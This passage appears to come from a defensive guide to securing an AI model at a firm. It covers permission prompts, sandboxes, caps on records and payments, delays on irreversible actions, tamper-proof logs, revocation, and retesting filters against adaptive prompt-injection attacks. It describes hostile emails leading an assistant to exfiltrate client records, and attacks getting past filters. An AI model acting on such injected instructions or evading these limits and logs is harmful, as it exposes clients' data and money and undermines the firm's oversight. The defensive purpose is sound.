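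The requests can also be clearer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes prompts that show a command but not its effect on the user's files, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether the user could undo the action. Asking less often also helps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report of 84% fewer requests when its agent could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. However, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

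### Limiting how much an attacker can take

Some attacks will get past the rules and the people as well. If an attacker can take r records an hour and the firm needs T hours to notice and stop him, he gets rT records unless he reaches a limit C first:

loss = min(rT, C).

Suppose the assistant has to work across all 2,000 clients and can send one client's records every second. An attacker could take everything in about 33 minutes. If the firm limits the assistant to 20 clients a day and someone reads the log every morning, the attacker gets at most 20 clients' records before anyone looks. The records database should enforce the limit, because the model can't change it there. It should also count all sessions together, because an attacker can send several emails. The firm can base the limit on past use. If the busiest day last year needed 14 clients' records, a limit of 20 will rarely interrupt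 anyone. A spending limit works the same way, but it needs both a daily total and a maximum per payment.

Shorter sessions reduce T when someone has fooled a face check. If an intruder takes over a ten-hour laptop session at a random moment, he has five hours left on average. With one-hour sessions, he has 30 minutes. But 1,000 employees would then each log in ten times a day, and at a false non-match rate of 3% the check would wrongly refuse them 300 times a day instead of 30. A compromise is to keep the ten-hour session but require a new check before the laptop opens client records. Short sessions help little against a hostile email, which can cause damage in seconds.

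Delaying irreversible actions gives people time to notice a problem. The firm could hold attachments to new addresses for 30 minutes, and payments to a changed bank account for one working day. It also has to alert someone who can cancel the action, through a channel the assistant doesn't control, or the money will leave a day later anyway. Regular clients and suppliers would rarely notice these delays.

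### Logs and revocation

A useful log entry records the action, the account, the model's version and score, the threshold, the rule that allowed the action, and the email or image that led to it. The last item matters most after an attack, because a firm that finds one hostile email can look up every session in which the assistant read it and every action that followed. The assistant must not be able to edit the log, and the firm should restrict who can read it, since it may contain private data.

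Revocation means withdrawing access already granted. Changing a password often leaves existing sessions open, so the firm also has to end those sessions and cancel any keys that the assistant holds. If each service checks current permissions before every action, the attacker's next request fails, but if services accept a pass that lasts an hour, the attacker may keep access for up to an hour. A tester can measure this delay by revoking a test account's access mid-task and timing its last successful action. After someone has fooled a face check, the firm should also turn off face login for the affected user until it knows how the attacker did it.

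### When to test again

A test result applies only to the model, rules and tools tested together. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, adaptive attacks on assistants protected by Progent succeeded between 0.5% and 7.7% of the time, depending on the assistant's model. The firm should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, the threshold, a rule or a tool, and whenever researchers publish a new kind of attack.

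Suppliers can also update a hosted model without telling anyone. To catch this, the firm could send the same 100 harmless test attacks through the filter every week and investigate if three or more get through. If the true miss rate rose from 1% to 5%, the first weekly test after the change would have about an 88% chance of raising an alarm. If the rate stayed at 1%, about 8% of weekly tests would raise a false alarm.

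The weekly test can detect changes in the filter but not in attackers' methods. Ma and colleagues point out that after a supplier retrains a filter on known attacks, an attacker can run his search again against the new version. At least some of the firm's tests should adapt to the new version in the same way, and the firm should record what the assistant did with each message that got through.
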